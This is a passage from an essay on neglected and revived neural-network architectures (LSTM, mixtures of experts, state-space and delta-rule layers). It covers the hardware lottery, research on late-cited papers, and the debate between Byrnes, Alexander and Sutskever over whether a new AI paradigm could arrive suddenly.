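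A trial at full size avoids most of these errors but can cost millions of dollars, so only a few organisations can run one. They have to use the results of cheap trials, which a huge number of people can run, to choose which designs to test.

Researchers can now partly remedy this by training models of increasing size and comparing the fitted curves, which can reveal a steeper curve before the new design has overtaken the old one. Beck and colleagues trained 672 models to compare xLSTM with the transformer this way. But such a study is expensive, and the answer can depend heavily on small differences in slope, as Gundlach's extrapolation did.

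### The hardware lottery

All researchers also use much the same chips. Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for when a design succeeds because it fits the existing chips and software, even though other designs may be just as good or better.

Hooker's main example is the long delay before neural networks themselves became practical. An ordinary processor passes its data through a single channel to memory, which is slow for the large matrix multiplications that networks require. Companies and universities built special chips for networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but too few customers bought them to pay for further development. Video game players had paid for the development of GPUs, which happened to suit networks as well. She cites a network that learned to recognise cats, for which a Google team used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 and another team used two processor cores and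 four GPUs a year later. Software was also an obstacle, because until the mid-1990s AI students learned LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules but made networks cumbersome to write.

Hooker overstates the role of chips. She writes that training a network with several layers on ordinary processors was impossible, but LeNet-5 had seven layers and trained on one in two to three days. The LSTM also won its handwriting contests without GPUs. Slow hardware limited the size of the networks, but the lack of data and components held them back at least as much.

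Hooker's warning that chips will hold back unusual network designs in the future is harder to dismiss. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million to develop and takes two to three years, and it pays off only if customers use it for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore optimise chips for network designs that are already commercially successful, which makes unusual ones relatively slower with each generation. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the concern that chips tuned for transformers will hold back text diffusion models, which write a whole passage at once and refine it over several rounds. Hooker's own example, from 2020, is capsule networks, but they had other problems besides slow chips.

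Researchers can sometimes change an architecture to suit existing chips. Hooker expected new chips and software to make it practical to skip individual weights scattered throughout a network. Mixtures of experts became standard by instead skipping whole blocks of weights. Each block is an ordinary matrix, which a GPU handles well. Mamba-2 likewise uses a simplified state matrix, which lowers quality somewhat but lets most of the calculation run on the GPU's matrix circuits.

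The hardware lottery gives reason to doubt that the winning design is the best possible. It is weaker evidence that researchers search badly, since a design that is fast only on a chip nobody makes is not really available to them. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

### A field 37 times larger

Most of the long delays began when few people worked on neural networks. The leading conference, NIPS (since renamed NeurIPS), accepted 144 papers in 1991, when Schmidhuber described fast weights, and 150 in 1997, when the main LSTM article appeared, according to Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*. In 2025 it accepted 5,290 of its 21,575 submissions, about 37 times as many papers as in 1991 (NeurIPS, 2025). ICLR, which did not exist in the 1990s, is now about the same size, with 19,525 valid submissions and 5,355 accepted papers (ICLR, 2026).

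These counts only roughly indicate how many people look for better architectures. The conference accepted about 150 papers a year throughout the 1990s, probably because its programme had no room for more, and many of those papers were about other methods. Most of today's papers have little to do with architecture either. Even so, the number of people searching must have grown a great deal.

If researchers picked ideas at random, the average wait for someone to try a given idea would shrink in proportion as the number of researchers grew. A field 37 times larger would cut a ten-year wait to about three months. The avoidable delays since 2010 show no such shortening.

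| Design | Means available from | Submissions to the conference that year | Years until it won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks on photographs | 2010 | 1,219 | 2 |
| Sparse mixtures of experts | 2013 | 1,420 | 4 |
| Linear recurrent layers | 2017 | 3,240 | 4 |
| Delta rule | 2021 | 9,122 | 3 |

Four rough estimates cannot establish a trend, and the later designs offered smaller gains, so fewer people had reason to hurry. But the table provides no evidence that a sevenfold growth in submissions ended neglect. One likely reason is that newcomers join the most successful line of research instead of spreading out. Another is that people have limited time to read, so each researcher knows a smaller share of the field as it grows. Someone who read ten papers a day could have finished the 1991 conference in about two weeks, but would need almost a year and a half for the papers of 2025.

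### Designs that nobody remembers

The known revivals are a biased sample because failed attempts are seldom recorded. When researchers counted failures too, as Jozefowicz and Greff did in their searches for a better LSTM cell, they found no clear improvement. So a list of famous revivals makes old papers look like a better place to search than they are.

The list is also biased in the opposite direction. A good design from 1991 that will return in 2040 is not yet on it, so the list leaves out the longest delays.

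Research on citations avoids some of this bias because it starts from all papers instead of the famous ones. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, examined 22 million papers from the natural and social sciences that other papers had cited at least once. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that people ignore for years and then suddenly cite a great deal. The team measured how far each paper fits this description with the formula

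B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

where cₜ is the number of citations in the t-th year after publication. To obtain ℓₜ, one draws a straight line from the count in the first year to the count in the peak year and reads off its value at year t. The sum runs up to the peak year. A paper whose citations rise steadily from 0 to 100 a year stays on the line and has a B of 0. If it instead gets no citations for 20 years and then 100 in the next, B is 950, which would put it among the top 1,000 papers. Five citations a year during the sleep would reduce B to about 180.

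Ke and colleagues found no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, since the values of B form a continuous range. High values are rare but much more common than chance would explain. When the team randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, no paper scored above about 30, while some scored more than 1,000 with their actual citations. Many of the highest-scoring papers became influential more than 50 years after publication. One is Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, now a basic tool of machine learning. Its citations did not surge until 2002.

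An idea can be familiar to thousands of people and still be unknown to those who could use it in a new way. For about 80% of the top 1,000 papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. The revived parts of neural networks fit this pattern well. State-space equations came from control engineering, the delta rule had stayed in use in signal processing, and the method for parallelizing it came from numerical analysis.

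Old, forgotten papers are not necessarily a good place to look for the next architecture. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015), whose data include computer science, cites an earlier finding that the longer a deeply sleeping paper sleeps, the less likely it is to wake, with the chance falling rapidly as a power law. Under such a law, each doubling of the sleep divides the chance by the same factor.

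Citations also measure attention, not whether a paper could have been useful earlier. The second-highest score in the collection belongs to a 1958 recipe for graphitic oxide, whose citations began to rise sharply in 2007. Physicists had isolated graphene in 2004, and the recipe gave chemists a way to make it. Before that, few people needed the recipe, just as few needed an attention mechanism that used less computation before language models had to process whole books. Ke's results show that late recognition is common across science, but not how much of it could have been avoided.

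### Jumps in capability and cuts in cost

Christiano's claim is about the size of improvements, so it matters what each revival achieved when it won.

| Revival | Improvement over the leading alternative | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM on handwriting, 2009 | 42% fewer wrong words | capability |
| Convolutional networks on photographs, 2012 | 37% fewer errors | capability |
| Sparse mixtures of experts, 2017 | a 17th of the multiplications for similar accuracy | cost |
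| State-space hybrids, 2024–2025 | 2.65 points on standard tests, up to 70% less memory | mostly cost |
| Delta-rule hybrids, 2025 | 3.8 points on an exam, up to 75% less memory for keys and values | mostly cost |

AlexNet made the clearest jump in performance. It beat its closest rival in the ImageNet contest by ten percentage points, whereas the winning error had fallen by two the year before. Most of S4's similarly large early lead on the Long Range Arena disappeared once other researchers trained the competing transformers better.

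Both clear jumps happened in small fields, before large companies had invested much in neural networks. The revivals since 2017 have mostly made models cheaper to train or run. Christiano's argument predicts this pattern, but there is another possible explanation. Developers who already have a good transformer prefer changes they can make layer by layer, and such changes are unlikely to do much more than save money.

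Saving compute can also increase capability, because a developer can use the saved compute to train a larger model. Compute budgets have grown about fourfold a year, so a design that halves the compute needed is equivalent to about six months of growth. By the later estimate, sparse experts typically give a gain of that size. The 17-fold reduction of 2017 would be equivalent to about two years if it held in general, and the transformer's estimated 352-fold gain over the LSTM at the scale of 2023 is equivalent to a little over four. The transformer's gain is the largest and most uncertain of these, and it came from a new design rather than a revival.

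The transformer also shows a weakness in the argument from smooth progress. Christiano remarked in 2021 that its arrival is hardly visible on a graph of translation quality over time. If its advantage grew with compute, as Gundlach's measurements suggest, it could arrive without a jump in quality and still turn out to be far better than what it replaced. A steady curve is therefore poor evidence that a much better architecture wasn't already available.

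### The dispute over a new paradigm

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, believes that large language models will never match people at long, ambitious projects such as founding and running a company. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that somebody will discover a very different kind of learning algorithm that can match people at such projects with remarkably little computation. He guesses that a single gaming GPU could train a system of human ability from scratch. He expects it to take at most about 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive results to a system far better than people at nearly everything.

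Byrnes takes up the objection that somebody would already have found such an algorithm. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare in technologies with enormous profit potential, and the few exceptions he lists are mostly from outside AI. He also points out that a large reward does not guarantee a solution. The Riemann hypothesis in mathematics remains unproven despite a long-standing million-dollar prize, though its proof may turn out to be short and elegant. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that nobody yet understands. He argues that because it exists, researchers must still be missing important ideas about learning.

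The revivals support Byrnes in part. They confirm that well-funded researchers can overlook a good design for several years, and the LSTM and the transformer confirm his point that the relationship between performance and compute can differ between architectures. But they offer little support for an algorithm that needs hardly any compute. Most neglected designs were overlooked because their advantages appeared only in large models or on long texts. Thousands of small trials should be good at finding an algorithm that excels on one gaming GPU, so its absence from current practice would mean that nobody has thought of it yet, not that researchers tried it and missed its value. The revived designs provide little evidence about such undiscovered ideas.

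One possible answer comes from Byrnes, who thinks such an algorithm would do nothing impressive until it was nearly complete. The neocognitron is a small-scale example. It had most of the parts of a modern convolutional network, but without backpropagation nobody could see how good the design was.

A commenter on Byrnes's post argues in detail that a weaker version would appear first. Early versions would waste compute, so a laboratory would have to run them on a large cluster, and they would automate much of AI research more than a year before a gaming GPU could train anything superhuman. Developers might also combine the new method with LLMs, which would blend its effects into existing trends. The commenter estimates that even for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, going from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more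 compute. Byrnes answers that the weaker versions might precede the impressive one by only a few person-years of work, and that parts of the new algorithm would add nothing useful to an LLM.

The record supports the commenter on this point. Every revived architecture went through weaker versions, often for years, and state-space and delta-rule layers entered large models alongside attention instead of replacing it. But people can anticipate a gradual advance only if they are following it. Convolutional networks had set records before 2012, yet AlexNet still surprised most computer vision specialists.

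Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, doubts that the need for a new paradigm would delay powerful AI by much. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. His figures match a version in which an approach of age a has an a / (a + t) chance of surviving another t years. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so it has a one in four chance of being succeeded within three years and an even chance within nine. For a change as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance is one in four within about five years and even within 16.

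The rule uses only the age of the current approach, and it is based on a short list of past breakthroughs drawn up in hindsight. Alexander suspects that it predicts breakthroughs too late, because the number of researchers keeps growing and AI systems will soon help. But the avoidable delays since 2010 did not shrink as the field grew, which is a reason to doubt that more researchers will bring breakthroughs sooner.

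His other argument implies that strong competition can leave better designs unused, because each company does best by improving what already works. He writes that leading laboratories will not risk money on a new paradigm while larger LLMs keep getting better. If progress stalls, they will spend a few confused months trying out proposals they already have, and scaling will then continue from where it stopped.

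Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, made a similar diagnosis in a November 2025 interview. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, in which the success of one recipe led every company to do much the same thing. He expects a return to research, now with very large computers. He also noted that AlexNet needed only two GPUs and the original transformer no more than 64, so researchers can show that a new idea works without using the largest computer. The company he runs has less computing power than its biggest rivals, so he stands to gain if he is right. Both of his examples also showed their value early, unlike the delta rule or the first fast weights.

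The laboratories' behaviour only partly fits Alexander's account. Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Nvidia and IBM all replaced most of their attention layers while scaling still worked, because the change cut costs and did not require them to start again. Moonshot moved quickly once it had a complete, tested design, and released the much larger Kimi K3 with the same kind of layer nine months after publishing Kimi Linear. But the delta rule had needed three years to go from a promising small experiment to an efficient training method. If the laboratories' unused proposals are as finished as Kimi Linear was in October 2025, a few months of confusion would be enough time to adopt one, but a proposal at the stage DeltaNet had reached in 2021 would take much longer.
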